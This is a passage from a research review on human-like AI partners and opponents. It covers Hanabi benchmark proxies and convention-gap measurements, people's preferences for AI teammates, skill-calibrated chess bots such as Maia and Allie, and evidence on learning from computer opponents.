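| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Clone refined with the penalty | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 |
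| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Clone | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Proxies with each other | 22.76 | 20.86 |

Off-belief learning did best in two-player games, although it uses no human data. DeepSeek-R1, a general language model from early 2025, chose its moves from a written description of the game. Its team lost all its lives and scored zero in more than half of its two-player games. Its results come from only 100 games, so its small lead in three-player games is uncertain.

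Agents rank very differently on the two parts of the challenge. Among the two-player agents limited to the released games, the clone predicted people best, with a log-loss of 0.86, but scored worst with the proxies. The best response to a clone had a log-loss of 10.82 and scored 19.41. A best response learns what to do alongside people but isn't trained to imitate them, so entrants can't judge a partner by how well it predicts people.

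More data helped a great deal. A best response to a clone trained on the full collection scored 22.59 with two players, almost as much as the proxies score with each other. But that clone learned from the same games as the proxies, so the agent had in effect practised with a partner very similar to the ones it was tested with.

### Newer scores, and a second human-like partner

The best scores found since then come from Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*. They had language models write a Hanabi-playing program, test it in games with a copy of itself and revise it for up to two hours. The finished program plays without the language model. In a hybrid version, a neural network then learns by self-play, with a penalty for choosing actions that differ from the program's.

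They tested these agents with the challenge's two-player proxies and with the Will-Hanabi bot, a program from the player community that follows the first level of the H-group conventions:

| Agent | With the challenge's proxies | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid based on GPT-6 Astra's program | 21.75 | 21.97 |
| Hybrid based on Claude Fable 5.1's program | 20.98 | 21.69 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
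| Claude Fable 5.1's program, no conventions given | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's program, conventions given | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Self-play | 13.60 | 3.96 |

In this test, the better hybrid beat off-belief learning by two points. These results are not leaderboard entries and should not be compared directly with the organisers' figures, because off-belief learning scored 1.3 points less here than in the organisers' run.

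The two columns differ on much of the rest. Of the 14 agents that Chirra and colleagues tested, off-belief learning came third with the proxies and twelfth with the bot. A description of the conventions made Claude's program much better with the bot and slightly worse with the proxies. Both partners are meant to represent players from the same community, but the bot applies fixed rules, while the proxies learned from people who mix strategies of many levels. An agent's rank can therefore depend on which human-like partner the benchmark uses.

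### The convention gap

A score doesn't show which human habits a proxy has kept. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, proposed a measure that can. For every card that a player plays, they calculate the probability that the play will fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. Over many plays,

convention gap = average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate

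In the earlier example, a Hanabi game opens with a hint about a single red card. Going only by the hint's literal meaning, playing that card has a 70 percent chance of failing. If players who act on such hints fail only 5 percent of the time, a gap of 65 percentage points, they must have inferred more from the hint than the card's color.

Fukushima and colleagues proved that the gap must be zero if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only the record of the game, and the partner's choice of action reveals nothing about the hidden cards beyond its literal result. Every deal that fits the record is then equally likely. The calculation assumes this, so its predictions are right on average, whichever cards the player plays. In a simulation of over two million plays that met the conditions, the gap was −0.01 points.

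A positive gap does not prove that the partners share a convention, because a partner who simply tends to hint at playable cards also produces one. The gap also does not measure skill, since an agent that plays only cards it is certain of has a gap of zero and never fails.

In 425 games between people on hanab.live, the literal prediction was a 31.4 percent failure rate, but the actual rate was 5.3 percent, a gap of 26.2 points. In an older experiment, in which people played with AI partners, the gap was 16.4 points, though it depended strongly on the partner. It was 24.1 points with an agent that chose and read hints by reasoning about intentions, and 6.2 points with one that used such reasoning for neither.

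### The hints that clones misread

Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, broke the gap down by situation and compared people with five levels of off-belief learning. Each level infers more from past actions than the one before. People and the higher levels were similar in common situations. When a player played a card immediately after the partner pointed it out by colour, the gap was 40.9 points for people and 40.3 for level 5.

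People stood out when a hint led them to play a card that the hint had not touched. If a partner points out a 4 when no stack has got past 2, the 4 can't be played yet, so the hint may mean that the missing 3 is in an agreed position. Players on hanab.live learn a convention of this kind, called the finesse. When people played a card after a colour hint to a different card, their gap was 61.3 points. In 193 of these plays, no hint had ever touched the card played. For those 193, the literal failure rate was 69.6 percent and the actual rate was 5.7 percent.

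To find out whether imitation preserves such habits, Fukushima and Puphal trained a clone on 1,700 of the challenge's released games. It reproduced the most common convention well, with a gap of 59.9 points for newest cards played right after a colour hint, where level 5 had 56.8. In the rarer situations it did not:

| Situation | People | Level 5 | Clone of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour hint to a different card | +61.3 | +13.7 | −5.7 |
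| Number hint to a different card | +41.1 | +10.3 | −8.1 |
| Newest card, never hinted | +48.8 | +23.5 | −32.0 |
| Older card, never hinted | +43.2 | +18.3 | −17.6 |

The estimate of −5.7 is imprecise (interval −21.6 to +12.9), but even the upper end is far below the human value. When the clone played a newest card that no hint had touched, it failed 95.5 percent of the time. It had learned that people sometimes make such plays, but not when to make them. As a control, the researchers trained a clone of level 5 on the same amount of data, and it kept most of level 5's pattern.

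The choice of partner probably exaggerates the loss. The clones scored zero in nearly every game with their own copies, so the researchers tested them with the level-5 agent instead, which seldom takes part in indirect hints. A person who read that agent's hints as finesses would also have played the wrong cards, so even a perfect copy of human habits might have done badly. The control doesn't remove this problem, because the clone of level 5 shared its partner's conventions. A cleaner test would pair the human clone with someone who uses the finesse.

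### Whether the result applies to the challenge

Fukushima and Puphal acknowledge that they did not measure the challenge's own proxies. The organisers could reply that these proxies learned from about 60 times as many two-player games. In the released games, about 1 percent of plays follow a colour hint to a different card. At about 24 plays per game, that makes roughly 400 such plays in 1,700 games and roughly 26,000 in the full collection. Fukushima and Puphal's results support this reply. When they increased the training data for the clone of level 5 from 1,858 to 20,000 games, the correlation between the clone's pattern of gaps and its source's rose from 0.84 to 0.97.

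The self-play stage could make the proxies either more or less human-like. It teaches them to avoid plays that fail, and the penalty discourages them from dropping human habits. But the penalty applies only in situations that arise during training, and two copies that stopped giving indirect hints would rarely receive any.

The published checks can't settle the matter. If the proxies replaced all of these plays with average ones, the share of known attributes per play would rise by only about 0.004, which is too small to show after rounding. The gap itself would be a much more sensitive check, and the organisers could calculate it from games the proxies have already played.

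The answer matters more than one might expect from the 1 percent figure. Fukushima and Puphal studied hanab.live games, where players were less uniformly successful. In those games, colour or number hints to a different card preceded 4 percent of plays, or nearly one play per game. If the proxies can't read such hints, an agent that has learned to give them will lose points in the challenge, even though the same hints would help it when playing with experienced people.

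### Whether proxies and people rank agents alike

A proxy can differ from people in many ways and still be useful if it ranks agents in the same order as tests with people do. The evidence, mostly from Overcooked, suggests that proxies can identify the best agent. In 2021, fictitious co-play did better than its rivals with both a human model and real people. In the 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, the agent that came first with people also scored highest on average with cloned proxies in five kitchens.

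Agreement about a clear winner is a fairly easy test, however. Researchers also use benchmarks to choose between methods that perform similarly, and there is little evidence about how well human-like models work for that. Self-play agents did worse with Carroll and colleagues' proxy, which could not adapt, than with people.

*Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) shows how the ranking of agents can change with their test partners. In the ring-shaped kitchen, an agent trained with a deliberately varied population did slightly better with people than the paper's own method. The researchers attributed this to the agent always walking anticlockwise, which people could presumably learn to follow. The same agent's performance declined with a varied set of weaker AI partners. Tests with proxies that can't adapt may underrate predictable agents.

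For Hanabi, no study found so far has tested the same agents with both the challenge's proxies and people.

### Which AI teammates people prefer

Even a perfect proxy would measure only the score, and people may care about other things. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 241 people each played Hanabi with two of eight AI agents. They played four games with each agent, the first for practice, and then rated its teamwork on statements about trust, predictability and understanding. The researchers compared these ratings with measures they could mostly calculate from games between AI agents.

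The table gives each measure's correlation with the teamwork rating. The last column excludes the one agent of the eight that moved at random.

| Measure | All agents | Without the random agent |
|---|---|---|
| How closely partners' actions depend on each other | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Variety of the agent's actions | −0.09 | 0.30 |
| Score in the games with people | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Score with its own copy | 0.45 | 0.17 |
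| Score with unrelated AI agents | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| How often it discards a card known to be playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |

People's scores with an agent only weakly predicted their opinion of it, although the researchers paid them a dollar per point. The correlation was 0.20, which accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in ratings, and the strongest measure accounted for only 11 percent. An agent's score with unrelated AI agents, a common way to judge cooperative agents, predicted almost nothing about people's ratings once the random agent was excluded.

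Siu and colleagues conclude that an agent's score with other AI agents predicts people's ratings better than its score with people does. An agent's score with a copy of itself is also the better predictor if the random agent is included, but without that agent, the score with people predicts ratings better. Most of the measures also have one value per agent rather than one per game, so they take only seven different values across the remaining agents. With so few agents, a measure can easily correlate with some other difference between them.

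The evidence about obvious mistakes is more direct. Participants could press a button to mark their partner's last move as questionable. When they pressed it after the AI had played a card, the card was already known to be unplayable in 43 percent of cases. A benchmark could count such moves alongside the score, since counting them requires no human judgement.

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, an earlier experiment by Siu, Peña and colleagues, found that people preferred an agent with hand-written rules to a learned one, although the two had similar scores. In the newer study, people gave agents trained by off-belief learning some of the highest ratings and ranked an agent trained with other-play low. Off-belief learning also scored higher than other-play when paired with the challenge's proxies. The proxy results and human ratings therefore agree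 in a small way, though this compares scores with opinions and the exact agents differed.

### What proxies at chosen skill levels would require

The challenge's proxies represent players who have mostly learned a shared system and average about 23 points out of 25, so results with them reveal little about how an agent would do with a beginner. In Fukushima and colleagues' data, when players on hanab.live played a card that no hint had touched, their failure rate was 46.2 percentage points lower than the literal prediction. For people in the older experiment with AI partners, the rate was 12.2 percentage points higher than predicted. Part of that difference comes from their partners, but a proxy with the hanab.live players' habits would be a poor substitute for the people in the older experiment.

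A benchmark with proxies at several levels would first need records of cooperative games in which each player has a rating, as chess players do. Adding random errors to a strong proxy, or stopping its training early, would repeat the mistake of weakening chess engines to imitate weaker players. Each proxy would have to be most accurate at predicting the moves of players at its own level, as the Maia models are.

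A proxy would also have to match human players in rare situations, where the right behaviour depends on the skill level. A proxy for experts should handle a finesse correctly, while one for beginners should miss it about as often as beginners do. For a situation that makes up 1 percent of plays, checking this would take about 1,700 human games at each level. That would give 400 examples, enough to measure a failure rate to within about 2.5 percentage points (one standard error). Finally, people at each level would play with a few of the same agents as their proxy, to check whether the agents rank in the same order with both.

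Language models might reduce the need for recordings, because researchers can describe the player they want in words. *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (Justus and Baber, 2025) tried this in a small hunting game where two players can cooperate to catch a stag or settle for a hare alone. Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, agreed with expert judges well beyond chance (κ = 0.60), while 30 ordinary participants hardly did (κ = 0.07). The model was therefore a reasonable stand-in for an expert but a poor one for the participants. Telling a model that it was risk-averse shifted its choices, so prompts can produce different kinds of player.

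The programs that language models wrote for Hanabi are a more promising basis for test partners, at least for imitating players who follow known conventions. Claude's program, written with the first level of the H-group conventions as instructions, scored 20.25 with the Will-Hanabi bot, close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. Researchers could request a similar program for each level of the conventions. But the conventions only describe how players at each level are supposed to play, so researchers would need records of those players' games to learn how often they make mistakes.

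## Practice opponents at a chosen strength

A practice opponent has to suit the person playing it. It helps to measure separately whether it plays at its stated strength, whether people enjoy playing it, and whether they learn from it. A program that mixes brilliant moves with absurd ones could win exactly half its games against someone, and so be the right strength for them, but they might still find the games tedious and learn little from them.

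### The strength on the label

Stockfish offers 21 skill levels, numbered 0 to 20. Below full strength, it is programmed to sometimes play a candidate move that its search rated as worse, and it does so more often at lower levels. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), a paper on chess language models, explains that the levels do not limit how deeply the program searches.

The rating of such a level depends heavily on how one measures it. *Mixture of Masters* quotes an estimate of about 2,204 for level 5, which comes from tournaments that Stockfish played against itself. To get opponents of known strength for rating a collection of chess programs, *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) matched level 5 against two engines with published ratings. It measured a rating of about 1,658, give or take 126 points, on a laptop. Two other Stockfish settings labelled 200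 points apart differed by only about 100 points in practice. By Elo's formula, the stronger one would score about 64 percent against the weaker, instead of the 76 percent that the labels imply.

These tests used different hardware and opponents, so their figures for level 5 can differ without either being wrong. Neither figure comes from games against people, though. A player rated 1,700 can't tell from them whether level 5 would be an even match or a one-sided one.

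### Why imitation models can beat the players they imitate

The target rating of a human-imitation model is also an unreliable guide to its strength. The Maia team wrote in its Lichess announcement that each Maia network plays above the level of the players it learned from. Individual players' mistakes tend to average out, so playing the network trained on 1,100-rated players is like playing a committee of them. *ChessArena* (2025), which tests language models at chess, puts this network at about 1,600 on sites where it plays people.

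Suppose that in some position, players of a given rating play the good move 40 percent of the time and each of three bad moves 20 percent of the time. A model that has learned these probabilities exactly, and always plays the move it rates most likely, will play the good move every time, even though it learned only from players who usually choose a bad one.

If the model instead picks moves at random according to their probabilities, it makes mistakes as often as the players do. Many programs allow a compromise through a setting called temperature, τ. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the example, the probability of the good move is 40 percent at τ = 1, 57 percent at τ = 0.5 and 99.7 percent at τ = 0.1.

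Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved that sampling at τ = 1 cannot produce a model better than the best player it imitates. If k players contribute equally to the training data, a perfect imitator f plays a mixture of their policies f₁ to fₖ. Its expected reward R is then the average of theirs:

R(f) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ max R(fᵢ)

An average can't exceed the largest number in it. A low temperature avoids this limit because it acts like a majority vote. The proof assumes all players face the same positions and that the model learns the mixture perfectly, which is only roughly true in chess.

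A model of beginners that always plays its top-ranked move is in effect taking a majority vote among them, which removes only the mistakes they don't share. If 60 percent of beginners fall for a trap, the model falls for it every time and does worse than they do in that position. As a practice opponent, it would always make the most common mistakes and never make the rarer ones, so someone who played it often could win by learning a few traps.

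The researchers also tested the effect by training models on Lichess games between players rated up to 1,000, up to 1,300 and up to 1,500. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on the two weaker groups both played at about 1,500, but the model trained on games up to 1,500 did not exceed that level. The researchers attribute this to a lack of diversity in that model's training data. One possible reason is that the mistakes better players still make are more alike. The ratings come from 300 games per model against Stockfish, which the researchers had first rated by having it play Maia bots on Lichess, so they are only indirect evidence of how the models would perform against people.

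Sampling at τ = 1 restores the variety of human mistakes but also introduces the model's own errors. Suppose that on each turn a model gives a total probability of 2 percent to moves that nobody at its target level would play. It would almost never play one if it always chose its top-ranked move, but with sampling it would play at least one in 55 percent of 40-move games (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). Strong opponents will take advantage of such a move, though weak ones may not notice it.

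### Allie's games with people

To measure how well a program matches its opponents, Zhang and colleagues, the developers of Allie, introduced the skill calibration error. They sort the program's games into groups by the human player's rating, each group 200 points wide. For a group of games B,

skill calibration error = |program's rating in B − players' average rating in B|

The program's rating here is a performance rating, calculated from its results using a table from the International Chess Federation. A program that scores 50 percent has the same rating as its opponents. If it scores 75 percent against players who average 1,500, the table adds 193 points, so its performance rating is 1,693 and its skill calibration error is 193.

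Four versions of Allie and a system based on Maia played 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people on Lichess over several weeks. The Maia system used the network closest to the opponent's rating. Three versions of Allie were set to match the opponent's rating. One did not search, one searched the same amount on every move, and one searched longer where it predicted a person would think longer. The fourth version had a fixed target rating of 2,500 and always played its top-ranked move.

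| System | Mean error | Largest error | Rating against 1,100-rated players | Rating against 2,500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allie, adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 1,196 | 2,528 |
| Allie, fixed search | 80 | 166 | 1,180 | 2,318 |
| Allie, no search | 127 | 351 | 1,134 | 2,136 |
| Maia, nearest network | 146 | 336 | 1,251 | 2,138 |
| Allie, top move, target 2,500 | 328 | 677 | 1,799 | 2,260 |

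By Elo's formula, a program that is 49 points too strong scores about 57 percent against the player it is meant to match, and one that is 146 points too strong scores about 70 percent. Over ten games, the player could expect about 4.3 points against the first program and 3 against the second. The errors have no sign, so the programs could instead be too weak by the same amounts and score about 43 and 30 percent.

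Maia and the version of Allie that matched its opponents without search did badly mainly because strong players beat them easily. Against players rated above 2,400, Allie without search scored 11.1 percent and Maia 12.5 percent. Avoiding random slips was not enough, since even the version of Allie that aimed for a 2,500 rating and always played its top-ranked move lost three quarters of its games against these players. That version's large mean error came mostly from games against weaker players, for whom it was far too strong. Adaptive search made Allie almost exactly as strong as 2,500-rated players.

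Against the weakest players, search made Allie's strength a slightly worse match. Allie was 34 points too strong for 1,100-rated players without search and 96 points too strong with adaptive search. Maia was 151 points too strong for them, far less than the gap of about 500 points that *ChessArena*'s figure suggests, so the size of the averaging effect depends on the conditions. A bot for players of all levels might work best if it sampled moves without search against beginners and added search as its opponents got stronger.

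Part of each measured error is also due to chance. If the games were spread evenly over five systems and eight rating groups, each combination would have about 187 games. The score for each combination would have a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points, or about 25 rating points, so even a perfectly calibrated program would show a mean error of about 20 points. Adaptive search therefore has a true error below the measured 49 points, and its lead over the version without search is too large to be due to chance.

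A small error is also an average over many people, so it doesn't ensure an even game for a player who is much better at tactics than at endgames, for instance, or whose rating is out of date.

### Players' reactions to Allie

Players could fill in a survey after each game. Of those who rated Allie, 38.6 percent strongly agreed that it was enjoyable to play, compared with 27.5 percent for Maia, and 28.9 percent strongly agreed that it was human-like, compared with 24.8 percent for Maia. People who enjoyed a game may have been more willing to answer. Allie also differed from Maia in its thinking times and resignations, so its moves alone may not explain the higher ratings.

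One player rated 1,139 compared Allie with weakened Stockfish, whose mistakes the player found bizarre. Novices might miss an obvious threat, the player wrote, but "they would never give up their queen for no reason." This player had faced the version of Allie with a target of 2,500, so the comment is more about the kind of mistakes a program makes than about how well its strength matched the player's.

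Besides the late blunders mentioned earlier, many complaints were about long pauses when there was only one reasonable move. A player rated 2,038, who faced the version without search, reported that Allie gave away a piece for no apparent reason in two games, a kind of mistake that sampling can cause. Another, rated 2,004, thought the version with adaptive search exchanged pieces too readily when already a piece down. People who are losing tend to keep pieces on the board so that the opponent still has chances to make mistakes.

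All the players knew they were facing a bot, which may have influenced their comments. The player who complained about the exchanges admitted that the opponent would not have aroused suspicion in a normal game. As a next step, Zhang and colleagues suggest a proper Turing test in which players would not know whether their opponent was human.

### Whether people enjoy playing a computer

Knowing that the opponent is a computer seems to reduce enjoyment by itself. *Game AI Not Fun?* (Ito, 2026) reviewed 20 experiments that compared human and computer opponents, and combined 25 results from nine of them. The games included dominoes, racing games and shooters. Ito expressed each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores.

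The combined effect was 0.63 in favour of human opponents, with a 95 percent interval from 0.32 to 0.94. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the human-opponent condition would score higher than a random person from the computer condition about 67 percent of the time. For motivation alone, which covers reported enjoyment and the wish to play again, the effect was 0.44, which lowers that figure to about 62 percent. The effects on arousal and positive emotion were above 1, but only two studies measured arousal and three measured emotion.

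In five of the nine studies, participants played a computer in both conditions, but the researchers told them that some opponents were people. The opponents' play therefore can't explain a difference between the conditions. The eight results from these studies range from −0.05 to 0.61, with a simple average of about 0.3. The largest effects came from two studies with human opponents, some of them friends of the participants, so those effects also include the pleasure of playing someone familiar.

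These results suggest that players who know they are facing a bot would probably enjoy the game less than they would against a person, even if the bot imitated people perfectly. Hiding that it is a bot might remove this difference, but it would mean deceiving the players. The results vary widely, though, and Ito warns that journals may have been more likely to publish positive findings.

The comparison with people matters less to someone who has no human partner available and is choosing between bots. The only randomised evidence on that choice comes from Tang and colleagues, whose Lichess bot played as either Maia or Maia-2 at random when people challenged it. Players asked for a rematch 41.2 percent of the time with Maia-2 and 40.3 percent with Maia. A difference this small would need about 24,000 games in each group to reach twice its standard error. The result suggests that Maia-2's more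 coherent play didn't put people off, but both bots imitate people, so the test doesn't show whether players prefer either to a weakened engine.

### What chess players learned from early computers

The best evidence that people improve by playing against programs comes from the first commercial chess computers, which went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but remained practically unavailable in the Soviet Union until 1989. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) used the two dates as natural experiments. Their data cover over 500,000 tournament games by more than 20,000 players between 1970 and 2000, and the main analysis covers 19,285 players. The introduction to their working paper gives larger totals, over 50,000 players and 1.6 million games, but its data section gives the smaller ones.

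The method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group improved instead of how strong it was. Suppose Western players gained 30 points on average over some period and Soviet players gained 19. If both groups would otherwise have improved equally, the extra 11 points are the effect of access to computers. The estimate can be checked after 1989, when Soviet players could also get computers, because the gap should then close.

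Access to chess computers raised ratings by about 11 points, with a standard error of 3. The gap between Western and Soviet players appeared only after 1977, and the two groups converged after 1989. By Elo's formula, an 11-point lead raises the expected score from 50 to 51.6 percent. In games between Western and Soviet players, access raised the chance of winning by 6 percentage points. That is more than 11 rating points would predict, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, though both measures show one.

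Gaessler and Piezunka knew only whether players lived where computers were on sale, not whether they used one. The effect on those who did was probably larger. On the other hand, something else that changed in Western Europe around 1977 could have helped its players. Several further results make this less likely:

- The benefit went mainly to players who were weaker than the best computer on sale at the time.
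- Players gained less where they had more human competition nearby. A density of chess events one standard deviation higher reduced the effect by about a quarter.
- Move quality improved more with the white pieces than with the black. Early computers always opened the same way as White, which made them better practice when the person took White, although the difference between the two colours was not statistically significant.

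The researchers also asked whether people learn the same things from computers as from human opponents. They defined a blunder as a move in the worst tenth by how much it weakened the player's position, according to Stockfish. The table shows the change in a player's chance of winning, in percentage points, compared with a player who had no access and whose opponent did not blunder.

| | Opponent did not blunder | Opponent blundered |
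|---|---|---|
| No access to computers | 0 | +32.4 |
| Access to computers | +7.7 | +37.3 |

An opponent's blunder added 32.4 points for players without access and 29.6 for players with access. The difference of 2.8 points has a standard error of 1.3, so it is statistically significant but imprecise. Players with access still won more often, whether or not the opponent blundered.

Gaessler and Piezunka attribute this to the computers' consistency. A machine doesn't get tired or lose concentration, so people who trained with one saw fewer careless mistakes and had less practice at exploiting them. Another possible explanation is that players with access to computers won more games without any help from a blunder, so their opponents' blunders changed fewer results. The researchers did not observe the training games, so they can't separate the two explanations.

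### What this implies for human-like opponents

If the researchers' explanation is right, a practice opponent should make the mistakes that people make. The researchers suggest that AI might train people better if it occasionally showed human-like flaws. A model that predicts blunders at a chosen rating seems a natural way to provide those flaws.

Their data contain no such model, however. The study compares having chess computers with not having them, and the lesson about mistakes is an inference from what those computers lacked. A weakened Stockfish also blunders, and it might provide the missing practice just as well. Showing otherwise would require evidence that players learn something from human blunders that they don't learn from artificial ones. This is plausible, since players learn to exploit a mistake by recognising the situations in which it tends to occur, and people overlook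 some threats much more often than others. But the study of chess computers provides no evidence either way.

Gaessler and Piezunka consider idiosyncratic mistakes, such as lapses of concentration, important. The averaging effect removes these mistakes when an imitation model always plays its top-ranked move. A human-like opponent meant to teach people to punish such mistakes would have to sample its moves and would need accurate probabilities for rare blunders.

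### Help during practice

How a program helps people during a game can greatly affect what they learn from it. In a 12-week experiment described on the researchers' website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, more than 200 chess-club students practised on the same app alongside lessons with their coaches. Each student played an engine calibrated to their level. The app alerted them when a position contained an important opportunity and explained the best move afterwards if they missed it. Randomly chosen students also got a button that revealed the best move on demand.

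Students without a button to ask for a move improved by 64 percent, and students with one improved by 30 percent. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?*, students used the button sparingly at first, but by the end they asked for a move every three to four moves. The gap remained in tests weeks later. Students with the button also enjoyed practice less, and many of them said they knew that relying on it was bad for their play.

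The researchers, Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, attribute the loss to a lack of productive struggle, meaning work on problems that are hard but still within reach. Students with the button also completed fewer training games, which may account for some of the gap. Both groups faced the same engine, so the experiment doesn't test the choice of opponent. It also included no students who trained without the app, so it can't show how much of the 64 percent came from playing the engine and how much from the alerts, quizzes and coaching.

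### Learning from superhuman play

People can also learn from programs that play nothing like them. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) examined 749,190 moves by professional Go players from before and after the release of a superhuman Go program. After the release, the players' moves became significantly better and closer to the program's suggestions, most of all early in the game, when it is hardest to judge who is ahead.

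A longer record makes the timing less clear. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the unsettled areas of the board depended on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. A high value means a move in one area can change the situation in several others. Professionals' games became more interconnected and closer to those of the engine Leela Zero, peaking from 2016 to 2019, after the program AlphaGo beat a top professional.

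The rise had begun around 2008, however, when Go programs were much weaker than professionals. The researchers link this to the first programs that used Monte Carlo tree search, but professionals may have been changing their style for other reasons. Nobody randomly assigned players to study with AI, and more complex play is not necessarily better. Cerioli and colleagues found that people's error rates still climbed through the middle of the game as fights accumulated, while those of a mixed group of tournament engines seemed to stay low.

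The Go results are evidence that people can learn from programs that don't play like humans, but they don't show that a superhuman program is a good practice opponent. Professionals can study an engine's suggestions between games and understand many of them, whereas a beginner who loses to the same engine may not know which of fifty moves to think about.

### Maia as a teaching tool

A model of human play could help players choose which mistakes to work on. Ashton Anderson, who leads the Maia project, told the University of Toronto that ordinary engines list every mistake but can't identify the ones a player should work on. Maia can show which mistakes are typical of a player's level. In one position from the announcement on Lichess, the Maia networks predicted that players stop choosing a tempting but wrong pawn move at a rating of about 1,500. A player rated 1,400 who makes this mistake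 could reasonably study it next. A mistake that none of the networks predicted is more likely to have been a lapse.

Anderson's team also proposed a personal version, trained on one player's games. The University of Toronto's *To err is not just human* explains that this version could point out the mistakes it correctly predicted the player would make, because these are probably habits. The project's website, Maia Chess, now offers a model with target ratings from 600 to 2,600 and recommends it for training, game analysis and coaching.

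Some evidence suggests that what players choose to review matters. In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert studied 52,000 people on a large online chess platform. Players who sought AI feedback on their failures played better afterwards, while those who sought it on their successes played worse. Players chose when to ask, so other differences between them may explain part of this pattern. They were far more likely to ask after a success, a habit that might be counteracted by a tool that directed them to their most instructive mistakes.

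A predictable mistake can still be hard to unlearn, because some errors are common when the right move is hard to understand. The Maia models also don't show why a player went wrong, and Jiao and colleagues showed that Maia-2 can make a novice's mistakes even when it has the relevant knowledge. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that Maia-2 can't currently replace skilled human tutors and coaches.

### The missing comparison

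We have found no randomised trial that compares human-like opponents with weakened engines on how much people enjoy playing them or learn from them. In the chess Turing test described earlier, the same players faced Maia and a weakened Stockfish, but the researchers asked whether the opponent seemed human and did not ask whether the games were worth playing.

Learning experiments have mostly varied the help players receive and kept the opponent the same. *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (2020) randomly assigned 60 people to four conditions and had them play short games from prepared positions on three consecutive days. They improved significantly over the three days, although their opponent was always Stockfish at full strength. Beginners can evidently improve at short exercises against an opponent that never blunders, but the experiment did not test whether another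 opponent would have taught them more.

A direct trial would have to match the two opponents by their measured results against people, because their labelled strengths could easily be a few hundred points apart. Both groups would need the same help and the same description of their opponent. The main outcome should be the players' results against people, with a separate measure of how often they punish a human blunder.

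Such a trial is feasible. If players' rating changes over three months have a standard deviation of 80 points, researchers would need about 110 players in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 30-point difference between the groups. To detect a difference of 11 points, the estimated benefit of having chess computers at all, they would need about 830 in each. Allie attracted more players than that in a few weeks, though keeping them in a trial for three months would be harder.
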